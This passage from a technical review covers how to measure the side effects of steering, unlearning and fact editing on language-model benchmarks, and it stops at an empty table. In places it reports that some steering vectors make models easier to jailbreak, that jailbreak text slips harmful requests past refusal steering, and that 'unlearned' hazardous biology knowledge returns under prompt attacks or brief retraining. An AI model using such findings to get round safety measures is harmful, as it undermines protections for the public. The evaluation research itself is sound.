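| Test | Unedited | 50 edits | 100 edits | Chance-corrected retention at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.4% | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 32.4% | 27.7% | 21.8% | 0.67 |
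| GSM8K | 81.9% | 65.9% | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 64.7% | 63.4% | 56.5% | Guessing rate unclear |

After 100 edits, the model had lost a third of its recall and almost all its arithmetic, but only 5% of its HellaSwag margin. Its TriviaQA score was above zero, so it could still write short answers. Its HellaSwag retention was also far above the 0.6 that a model could reach without the question, so this model must still have been relating endings to questions.

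Two Llama models in the same experiment broke down completely and produced nonsense such as random punctuation. They scored zero on TriviaQA and GSM8K and about 26% on HellaSwag, but 48% on TruthfulQA. If 48% is the baseline for a broken model on TruthfulQA, Qwen lost about half of its margin above that baseline when it fell from 64.7% to 56.5%.

Removing layers can produce the opposite order. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, starting with the last. They tracked MMLU and the average of six tests scored by likelihood, including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. The six-test average declined steadily, while MMLU stayed level until removing one particular layer made it plunge. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Llama-2 models, where MMLU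 stayed level and then fell suddenly after about half the layers were removed.

Bick and colleagues then got the opposite result in the same model. They took the smallest version that still did well on MMLU, with about 4 billion parameters, and switched off a single attention head. The MMLU score fell from 66.3% to 24.4%, about chance, while the average on the six likelihood tests went from 39.1% to 39.2%. The head condenses each lettered option into one position, where a head in the next layer can read it. Without it, the model could no longer match an answer to its letter, which the likelihood tests don't require.

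The unchanged average is weak evidence of robustness. If it is a simple mean of the six accuracies, guessing would score about 33%, so the shortened model had little commonsense ability left to lose. The experiment still suggests why two commonsense tests can give different results. CommonsenseQA with lettered options requires the same step as MMLU, so an edit that disrupts that step could lower CommonsenseQA scores without affecting HellaSwag scores.

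### Removing whole components

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed entire groups of components from two small hybrid models. A hybrid combines ordinary attention with a second mechanism that uses less compute and carries a running summary of the text. The second mechanism is linear attention in Qwen3.5-0.8B and a state-space model in Falcon-H1-0.5B. Removing a whole group of components is a much coarser change than steering, erasure, fact editing or unlearning. In Qwen, removing attention means skipping 6 of the 24 layers, and removing linear attention means skipping the other 18.

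| Model and part removed | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, nothing | 35.0% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 28.5% | 1 |
| Qwen, attention | 0% | 21.4% | 34.1% | 26.7% | 82 |
| Qwen, linear attention | 0% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 23.0% | 35,200 |
| Falcon, nothing | 40.0% | 56.8% | 51.2% | 22.3% | 1 |
| Falcon, attention | 0% | 22.8% | 36.9% | 22.7% | 3.2 |
| Falcon, state-space model | 3.0% | 22.4% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53 |

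The model lost its measurable knowledge as completely as its mathematical ability. Its MMLU score fell to chance or below in all four cases, while its GSM8K score fell to zero in three and to 3% in the other. Borobia and colleagues call mathematics the most fragile ability because of the GSM8K results.

Qwen's HellaSwag score fell by 17.5 points without attention and by 24.8 without linear attention. Falcon's fell by 14.3 points without attention and by 24.7 without the state-space model. Without attention, Qwen kept 34% of its margin above chance and Falcon kept 45%, while removing the other component left both with less than a tenth. The researchers suggest that commonsense depends more on the component that uses less compute, which is linear attention in Qwen and the state-space model in Falcon. A simpler explanation is that HellaSwag is scored by predicting text, and in each model the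 removal that raised perplexity more on ordinary text also lowered the HellaSwag score more.

They also call TruthfulQA the most robust test, but both models started close to chance. The paper doesn't state the guessing rate. With four or five options per question, it would be 20% to 25%, so Falcon had no measurable ability to lose and Qwen was only a few points above chance. Qwen's fall to 23.0% could have eliminated that whole margin.

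Removing attention from only the first third of Falcon's blocks showed a clearer difference between knowledge and commonsense. MMLU dropped to 27.8%, a corrected retention of 0.09, while HellaSwag dropped only to 44.2%, a retention of 0.73. But HellaSwag is sensitive to some early layers. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing the first layer of GPT-2 Medium lowered its HellaSwag score from 46.5% to 29.0%, close to chance, while removing layer 5 left the score unchanged.

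### Steering moral judgement

Steering disrupts a model much less than removing layers does, and at moderate strengths HellaSwag and MMLU scores can hold up about equally well. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used steering to change how strongly context affects Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's moral choices. They paired each dilemma with a version that stressed the consequences, added emotional detail, or replaced a stranger with someone close. For each kind of context, they computed a steering vector as a weighted average of the activation differences between the paired versions. After adding the vector, they rescaled the activation to its original length.

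MMLU accuracy changed little across the range of strengths:

| Vector | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 67.7% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| Emotion | 65.8% | 68.0% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 66.9% |
| Relationships | 65.7% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.5% | 67.0% |

Even the lowest corrected retention is 0.93. HellaSwag scores also fell at the extremes, and Sauter and Schirmer report an overall drop of 1 to 3 points across their benchmarks. With the consequences and emotion vectors, the HellaSwag score was highest at a nonzero strength, though by less than a point. Neither test's score clearly fell before the other's.

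Everyday moral judgement declined much more. On the commonsense morality section of ETHICS, the third benchmark, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.6% with the emotion vector at −5. If guessing would score 50%, the model lost more than half its margin over chance. Part of that drop may be intended, since the vector is meant to change moral judgements. At +4, the same vector raised accuracy to 72.2%.

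The average over all five sections of ETHICS fell by less than three points at −5, partly because accuracy on two of the sections did not change. It was 49.7% on deontology and 50.1% on justice at every strength of every vector. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also produce constant scores, so these results may not reflect robustness.

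## Has the ability gone, or only the means of showing it?

A model that answers "yes" to everything scores about 50% on a balanced yes/no test, however much it knows. In the same way, an edit can lower a score without removing the knowledge or skill behind it. A lower score has four common causes, each with its own sign:

| Cause | What the edited model does | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge or skill | Doesn't know the fact or can't do the step | Valid but wrong answers in every format, wherever the right option stands |
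| Broken answer format | Writes something the scoring software can't read | Many invalid answers, and sometimes a score below the guessing rate |
| Bias towards one option or towards refusing | Picks C, or declines, whatever the question | One response is far too common, or accuracy depends on the right option's position |
| Build-up of small errors | Makes slightly more mistakes at each step | Short questions hardly suffer, and losses grow with the length of the solution |

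A drop in scores can have more than one cause. When researchers clamped Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature, the model chose option C too often, but it also did worse on GSM8K, which is not multiple choice.

### Scores below the guessing rate

A model that has lost all the knowledge being tested but still answers with a letter scores about 25% on a four-option test. So does a model that always answers C, provided each letter is correct equally often. A score well below 25% usually means that many of the answers weren't valid letters.

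In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) got such a score by steering Gemma-3-12B. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much more active each was on worked solutions than on ordinary text. For each of the top three, they added the feature's direction at layer 22, scaled to twice its highest activation on the worked solutions. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens per question.

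| Feature steered | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| 1053 | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 578 | 33.3% | 26.7% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 6. When steered with feature 1053, the model got 27, too few for lost knowledge alone to explain. If its valid answers were no better than guesses, only about 54% of its answers were valid. If they were as accurate as the unsteered model's, only 36% were valid. Many of the features that Ma, Liang and colleagues studied respond to stock phrases such as "Let's break down", so the steered model may have repeated a phrase like that until it ran out of tokens. Confirming this would require reading the outputs.

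The AIME result is weaker evidence. The test has only 30 problems, so the fall from 26.7% to 10.0% with feature 0 is a drop from eight right answers to three, which could be chance. AIME answers are also whole numbers that a model is unlikely to guess, so accuracy can't fall meaningfully below the guessing rate.

Siu and colleagues counted invalid answers in their steering benchmark. The steered models had to answer each multiple-choice question with a single token, and an answer was invalid if it matched none of the options. The table pools the results for five steering methods and five targets.

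| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPQA (expert questions) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Commonsense morality | 2.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| TwinViews (political opinions) | 35.1% | 66.7% | 0.1% |

Steered Llama gave invalid answers to two thirds of the political questions but to only 30 of 11,200 GPQA questions. It could evidently still answer with a letter, so it was probably declining to take sides. Siu and colleagues attribute the invalid answers to steering, but they don't report a count for the unsteered model, and results from their other settings suggest that Llama often declines even without steering. The share of invalid political answers was slightly lower, at 64.7%, without the filter that rejects disruptive steering, and higher, at 74.9%, under conditional steering, which is meant to leave unrelated prompts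 unaffected.

Almost no answers on GPQA were invalid, but this doesn't conflict with the Gemma-3 result. The steering was gentler, and a model that must answer in one token can't produce irrelevant text before it gives a letter.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a solution has t steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. Then

chance of a right answer = pᵗ

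If an edit lowers p from 0.99 to 0.97, a one-step question loses 2 points, while a twenty-step solution loses 28:

| Steps | Before the edit | After the edit | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 0.36 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to s:

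H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The edit triples the error rate per step, so H, the longest solution the model can complete at least half the time, falls from 69 steps to 23.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that p is the same for every step, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The result depends heavily on independence. For example, if the edit makes the model fail every step of 2% of problems and doesn't affect the rest, average step accuracy still falls to 97%, but success on twenty-step problems falls only from 82% to 80%.

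Self-correction also reduces the loss. If the model corrects half of its errors both before and after the edit, success on twenty steps falls from 90% to 74%. But if the edit also destroys its ability to detect errors, success falls from 90% to 54%, a larger drop than in the original calculation.

Step accuracy isn't constant in practice. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Some of the decline came from the length of the text, because accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further. Larger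 models were no less prone to this effect, but earlier mistakes didn't affect models that reasoned before answering.

None of these models had been edited, but the result suggests that pᵗ may understate the damage to long answers. An edit that causes harmless slips, such as a wrong remark that doesn't enter the calculation, could make a fatal error more likely later in the solution. Earlier mistakes could also make it harder for the model to recover.

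### Comparing GSM8K with multiple choice

If an edit damages every step equally, retention will be lower on GSM8K, where problems take several steps, than on a multiple-choice test that takes one. Taking the t-th root of GSM8K retention, where t is the number of steps, gives a rough retention per step that can be compared with retention on the multiple-choice test.

When Llama 3.1 8B was steered with refusal feature 28305 at clamp 3, it kept 0.09 of its GSM8K score and 0.65 of its chance-corrected MMLU score. If a typical GSM8K solution has five steps, retention per step is 0.09^(1/5), or 0.62, about the same as for MMLU. The number of steps could therefore account for nearly the whole gap between the two scores. At clamp 2, however, the model kept 0.97 of its GSM8K score, or 0.99 per step, and 0.89 of its MMLU score, so weaker steering did less harm to arithmetic steps than to MMLU questions.

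The five-step figure is an assumption. Retention per step at clamp 3 would be 0.45 with three steps and 0.74 with eight. MMLU questions don't all take one step either.

The build-up of errors across steps is a less convincing explanation for very large losses. After 100 medical edits, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 81.9% to 1.1% on GSM8K. If each problem takes five steps, the model would have to keep only 42% of its earlier accuracy on each step, and a loss that large would also be obvious on one-step sums.

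Researchers could test whether small errors build up across steps by grouping problems by the number of steps in the reference solution. If errors do build up, the logarithm of retention should fall linearly with the number of steps, starting from almost no loss at one step. If the edit has only broken how the model presents its final answer, retention should be about equally low for any number of steps.

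### Scoring the same answer in different ways

Likelihood scoring can show whether the answer format is lowering a model's score. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one that compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and one that scores each option's full text, as is usual for HellaSwag. Neither requires the model to write a valid answer, so if the score recovers under one of them, the format probably caused at least part of the drop.

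The scoring method can make a large difference on multiple-choice tests. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that after RMU was used to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, only 40% of the model's answers on that subject were one of the four answer letters. Scoring the model's written output counts the other 60% as wrong, while comparing the letters' probabilities gives an answer to every question.

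The scoring rule can also change which model looks more damaged. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that made Zephyr and two unlearned versions of it answer hazardous biology questions correctly. They counted a search as successful if the text was short enough.

- When the right letter only had to beat the other three, both unlearned models did slightly worse than the original.
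- When the right letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both did much worse, as one would expect if unlearning had damaged the format.
- When the model had to write out the answer, the RMU version did worse than the original, but the NPO version did better.

Models also tend to recognise answers that they can't produce. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), edited models that couldn't state a fact when asked directly still picked it from a list of candidates 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the intact Qwen3-8B. The edit targeted those facts, but the same difference appears in knowledge that should have survived. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that unlearned models retained such knowledge better in formats that require recognition than in those that require generation.

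A model that can pick the right answer from a list but can't produce it unaided may have only a weakened memory of it, just as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. Choosing correctly therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is intact. Comparing the two formats is fair only if both test the same facts. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) provides multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions matched to test the same knowledge.

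GSM8K has no options to compare, so researchers have to relax the rule for extracting the answer from the text. A strict rule might accept only a number that follows "The answer is", while a lenient one takes the last number the model wrote. If the lenient rule raises the edited model's score much more than the unedited one's, the edit damaged the format of the model's answers. But lenient rules also make mistakes. On a multiple-choice test, a rule that accepts any capital A would count "A patient with a fever" as a choice of option A.

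### Moving the right answer

Shuffling the options can separate lost knowledge from a preference for one letter. Suppose an edit lowers a model's score from 85% to 55%. It may have made the model pick C on half of the questions regardless of their content, or it may have removed the knowledge needed for half of them, so that the model guesses at random. The average score is the same, but accuracy by position is not:

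| Effect of the edit | Right answer at A, B or D | Right answer at C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks C on half of the questions | 42.5% | 92.5% | 55% |
| Guesses on half of the questions | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Researchers can measure this by asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. If the edit adds a fixed amount to the log probability of C, averaging each option's log probability over the four versions cancels the bias, and the score should return to about 85%.

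An edit meant to change something else could plausibly disturb a model's choice of letter, because activations contain information about answer position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) steered Llama-3.2-3B while it was writing multiple-choice questions. Steering moved the right answer from A to B in over 22% of 200 questions for which the model would normally have put it at A. This evidence is only indirect, because writing questions is a different task from answering them.

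### Reading the worked steps

Scoring only the final answer gives a solution with one arithmetic error the same score as a page of nonsense. Sinha and colleagues use a finer measure, step accuracy, which counts a step as right if it follows from the previous result, even when that result is wrong. If a model writes 12 × 3 = 38 and then 38 + 4 = 42, the second step counts as right.

High step accuracy with many wrong final answers suggests that small errors are building up across steps. Low step accuracy from the first line suggests a lost skill, and correct sums on the wrong quantities suggest a problem with reading or planning. The edited OLMo-2 that found the right number of sheep in each city but added them up wrongly had lost very little by this measure.

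*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates mistakes in processing the current item from mistakes in a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context harmed the counter far more than the processing. An edit to the model's representations that had the same effect would lower scores on long problems even if the model could still do each calculation in isolation.

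A model can know facts but fail to combine them. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, unlearned models often judged a statement and a proposed reason for it correctly, but couldn't tell whether the reason explained the statement. This looks more like a weakness in reasoning than lost knowledge, although only a comparison with the unedited model could show whether unlearning caused it.

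### Retraining for a few steps

If an edit has blocked an ability without destroying it, very little training should bring it back. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues used RMU to lower a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%. Corrected for guessing, retention rose from 0.12 to 0.95. Five examples of other material can't contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

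Researchers can test for collateral damage in the same way, by briefly training the edited model on the ability it seems to have lost and measuring how fast the score returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examines retained and unrelated data as well as the forget set. After a single round of unlearning, the main directions in the model's activations had hardly moved, and relearning quickly reversed the small changes.

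Retraining can also teach the model something new. Feng and colleagues tested this on Phi-1.5 with questions about fictional authors from a dataset created after the model's release, so the model couldn't have known anything about them. Training on 100 to 500 of the questions still raised accuracy on held-out ones. The questions evidently had patterns the model could learn without knowing the authors. In other experiments, models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the text used for unlearning.

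If an edited model recovers quickly on GSM8K after training on GSM8K solutions, it may only have relearned how to set out an answer. Training on sums in a different format would be a better test of arithmetic. The unedited model should get the same training, to show how much the model would improve without the edit. Training a model that never had the ability, such as an early checkpoint, would also help. Suppose an edit lowers a score from 80% to 30%, and training on 50 examples brings it back to 75%. If the same examples take an early checkpoint from 30% to only 35%, most of the ability probably survived the edit. If the checkpoint also reaches 75%, the fast recovery is no evidence that any of the ability survived.

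## How can the choice of control tasks hide damage?

A low score can exaggerate the damage from an edit, as when a model knows an answer but no longer gives it in the right form. Researchers can also miss damage because their control tasks couldn't have detected it. At least six forms of this mistake appear in published studies, including some that are otherwise careful.

### One test for everything

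Many researchers look for collateral damage mainly with MMLU, which never requires a long written answer.

A study of conflicting knowledge shows what MMLU can miss. When a source in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model sometimes ignores the source. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, steer models to follow the source instead. They compare their own method with SPARE, an older one that steers many sparse autoencoder features at once. In the main experiments, both methods steer only the last token of the prompt. These are the scores for SPARE, in percent:

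| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, last token | MMLU, all tokens | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 53.0 |

Steering the last token with SPARE changed MMLU by less than a point but lowered GSM8K by 3 to 10 points. Gemma kept 98% of its chance-corrected MMLU score and 85% of its GSM8K score. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only on MMLU, SPARE would have looked harmless.

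### Large changes behind "virtually unchanged"

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards or away from nine traits, such as sycophancy, and found that some of the vectors made the models much easier to jailbreak. To check that steering hadn't simply broken the models, they ran MMLU and TriviaQA and published the scores for three of the traits. They describe performance on both tests as "virtually unchanged", with maximum changes "typically below 5%". Ten of the twelve maximum changes they list are below 5%, but the other two are 8.5 and 12.3 points.

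Steering away from self-awareness at a strength of −1.5 produced two large changes, both in MMLU. Llama-2 7B fell from 59.6% to 51.1%, losing a quarter of its margin above guessing, while Qwen2.5 7B rose from 46.1% to 58.4%. The average change across all six models was only +0.2 points, because Qwen's rise cancelled Llama's fall. Llama's score fell in all six steered settings, by an average of 6 points.

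The rise in Qwen's score isn't reassuring either. Before steering, Qwen scored 20 points below the smaller 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, probably because it was losing points because of the answer format. The 12-point rise shows that the edit changed how the model answers. Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU in every setting, which is below chance, so the test couldn't have detected any loss of knowledge.

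Averages can also hide what an edit mainly does. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, and that aggregate metrics masked this. An average is less misleading when the separate scores appear beside it, as in SteerScope.

### Choosing the strength on the reported tests

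In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from drifting out of their usual role as a helpful assistant. They computed a direction v that runs from the average activation during role-play to the average during normal assistant behaviour, then set a minimum τ for each activation's position along it:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v has length one and τ is 5, a token at 3 moves up by 2, and a token at 6 doesn't move.

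The researchers tried many combinations of minimum value and layers on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each one, they measured the reduction in harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts and added up the percentage changes on four capability tests: IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. They picked the combination with the best trade-off and reported its scores on the same four tests. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no apparent loss of capability.

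A reduction of 60% is much too large to come from picking a lucky setting, but the finding about capabilities is less certain. If each of 20 settings truly lowers the score by 2 points, and each measurement has an independent error of 1.5 points, the best-looking setting will show a gain of about 0.8 points on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same questions and so share some of their error. Adding up the changes can also hide damage, because a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another, and the 171 questions in EQ-Bench count as much as the 1,400 from MMLU-Pro.

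Testing the chosen setting on new questions would remove the bias. Lu and colleagues used only samples of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, so they had unused questions for such a test. They tested the chosen setting on further conversations, but to look for harmful behaviour, not lost capabilities. They call their set of benchmarks limited.

Zhang and colleagues also used their side-effect checks to choose some steering strengths, rejecting ones that worked better on the target but did worse on the checks. This is a sensible method, but the same checks then understate the side effects.

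### A gentler edit during the test

The software that Zhang and colleagues used for testing steers every token by default. They changed it to steer only the last token of the prompt, to match their main experiments. That was a fair test of their own use of steering, but it gives little evidence about the effects of steering every token, as many other researchers do. When SPARE was applied to every token, MMLU fell to between 23% and 30%, close to chance, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. With Zhang and colleagues' own method, which steers only 8 to 10 features in this setting, MMLU stayed between 62.5% and 67.1% when every token was steered.

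Sometimes the edit may not be applied during the control task. In the results from Li, Fastowski and colleagues, all four Qwen models have the same TriviaQA scores, to one decimal place, in every steered setting as without steering, even though steering changed their MMLU scores. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so an unsteered model would give identical answers on every run. The most likely explanation is that steering was not active during the TriviaQA test. The paper also describes the steered tokens inconsistently, as the tokens of the prompt in one place and those after it in another. Comparing a few edited and unedited answers word for word would catch this kind of error.

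### Control data that match the protection

Some methods protect an ability by training on examples of it. If the control task uses similar examples, it tests the model where the protection is strongest. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question of what an edit should leave alone into three parts:

- **General specificity** means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
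- **Control specificity** means that behaviour closely related to the target survives.
- **Robust specificity** means that the related behaviour also survives when the inputs change, for instance under attack.

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks reviewed, eight included tests of general specificity, two of control specificity, and none of robust specificity.

In their own experiments, the researchers steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The models still had to refuse harmful requests, so all five steering methods used examples from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, to protect this behaviour. The researchers then tested refusal on other JailbreakBench requests, with and without jailbreak text in front of them. The table shows safety scores, where 1 is best. The steered scores are averages over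 the five methods.

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Plain requests, steered | With jailbreak text, unsteered | With jailbreak text, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Steering looks nearly harmless on plain requests, but all four models became clearly less safe when jailbreak text was added. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in Qwen's activations. Jailbreak text moves a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie, so steering that makes the model answer harmless requests also makes it answer the disguised harmful one.

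Factual recall showed the same pattern. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a source in the prompt rather than memory, while protecting their ability to answer from memory when there was no source. Recall held up in the ordinary closed-book test but got substantially worse when the prompt contained an irrelevant fact, such as the winner of the 1996 basketball championship when the question was about 1994.

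Null-space protection and LOCUS carry a similar risk if the control questions resemble the sample of text that decides which directions to protect.

### Locality and perplexity after fact edits

Researchers who edit facts often rely on locality questions and perplexity, both of which missed serious damage in the early studies of fact editing.

Perplexity is insensitive to lost facts because it averages over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict without knowing any particular fact. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text depend on rare facts, and an edit makes the right token 20 times less probable each time. The average loss rises by 0.03, which raises perplexity by only 3%.

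Locality questions usually have short answers, so they can miss changes in longer text. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for such changes after ten ROME edits to Llama-3 8B. They had the original and edited models write free answers to the same prompts and asked another language model to describe how the answers differed. A separate model then used that description to guess which model had written new answers. The researchers kept only the descriptions that led to better-than-chance guesses, after correcting for the number tested.

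The edits barely changed the model's answers to yes/no questions about its personality and values. But in free text, it often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. On BOLD, a set of prompts often about particular people or groups, an average of 37 out of 50 proposed differences passed the check.

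Pope and colleagues also tested a Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. No differences passed on the personality prompts, but ten out of 50 passed on BOLD, where the model left more blanks and made more factual mistakes. A researcher who used only the personality prompts would have found no damage. They didn't ask locality questions or measure perplexity, so their results don't show how those tests would have done on the same models.

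### How many questions are enough?

Even a well-chosen control task can miss a loss if it has too few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n questions as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions and a score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The difference between two separate scores has a larger error because both are uncertain. If an edit lowers the score to 65%, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, so the 5-point loss could easily be due to chance.

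Paired comparison reduces this error by comparing the two models question by question. Many questions are easy or hard for both models, and these no longer add noise. If b is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and c is the share that go from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

The table assumes that b is 8% and c is 3%. Its last column gives the probability that a real 5-point loss will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

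| Questions | Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant loss | Chance of detecting a 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Separate scores | 4.7 points | 9.2 points | 19% |
| 200 | Paired | 2.3 points | 4.5 points | 58% |
| 1,000 | Separate scores | 2.1 points | 4.1 points | 67% |
| 1,000 | Paired | 1.0 point | 2.0 points | over 99% |

Pairing takes no extra work if the researcher keeps the result for each question. It helps less when an edit changes many answers in both directions. In Liu's experiment on medical questions, almost a quarter of the answers changed. At that rate, the paired error on 1,000 questions would be 1.5 points instead of 1.0.

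Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. Using several questions about the same passage makes the results less certain, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On one reading test, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

Averaging several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this minimum to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

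A loss that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In experiments by Goyal and Daumé, two methods lowered Llama 8B's MMLU score from 55% to 48% and 47%, a loss of about a quarter of its margin above guessing. They report that neither loss was significant on the 500 questions they tested. If the scores are treated as independent, both losses are more than two standard errors, so a different test might well have found them significant.

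To show that an edit is harmless, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then check that the whole margin of error stays within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fixes its limits in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

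### What a random direction adds

Significance tests show whether a score really fell, but not whether the edit's direction caused the drop. A random-direction control tests for that if the random vector is applied at the same layer and tokens as the real one. For a weight edit, the equivalent control is a random change of the same size.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) uses this control at five strengths, alongside a vector meant to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model rely more on text in its prompt. At every strength, the random vector changed the model's next-token predictions 54% to 60% as much as the real one, measured by KL divergence. Almost any vector of that size would therefore have caused more than half of the change.

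The same study ran 1,000 questions each from MMLU and ARC. At strength 20, MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, about one standard error, and the random vector did about as much harm. That drop is 13% of the model's accuracy above chance, so even 1,000 questions leave some doubt about the size of the damage when a model starts close to chance. Closed-book recall stayed near its original 31.6% up to strength 25, then fell to 29.8% at 30 and 28.2% at 40, so a test at strength 20 alone would have missed the decline.

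A random vector is a fairly gentle control, because it barely overlaps with any particular feature. In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/√4096, or 0.016. A push of 20 units along a random vector therefore shifts a feature's reading by about 0.3, while the same push along a direction with an overlap of 0.1 shifts it by 2. If the real edit does more harm than random vectors, that may only be because it follows a direction the model uses. Steering towards an unrelated concept, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Western philosophy, helps to test this. Researchers should also try several random vectors, since any one may have an unusual effect.

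### Cheaper tests and acceptable losses

This testing can be expensive because each additional strength or random vector means running every test again, and long answers take much more computing than multiple-choice questions. But some broad checks are cheap. The method from Pope and colleagues costs about $0.09 for each difference it proposes and checks, or about $18 for the 200 differences in one full comparison.

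Small versions of popular benchmarks save money, but they can reveal only large losses. With 100 questions and a score of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points. Perplexity on well-written text also takes little compute to measure, but some increases are intended. For example, a model steered away from toxic language should assign toxic text a lower probability than before.

These short tests leave out much of what people use models for. Multi-turn conversations, open-ended questions and tasks in which the model acts as an agent can expose failures that don't show up in a single multiple-choice answer. It would also help if researchers used the same benchmarks and looked for cases where their own methods fail.

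A small loss also may not matter for a particular use. A developer who makes a shopping assistant less flattering may not care about its competition mathematics, and many would accept slightly lower scores for 60% fewer harmful answers. Developers therefore have good reason to concentrate on the abilities that users need. But they can't conclude from a small average loss that an edit preserves general capabilities, because the model may have completely lost one subject, as happened with virology after unlearning.

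### A minimum battery

A basic set of control tasks could have five tests of 1,000 questions each:

| Ability | Test | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
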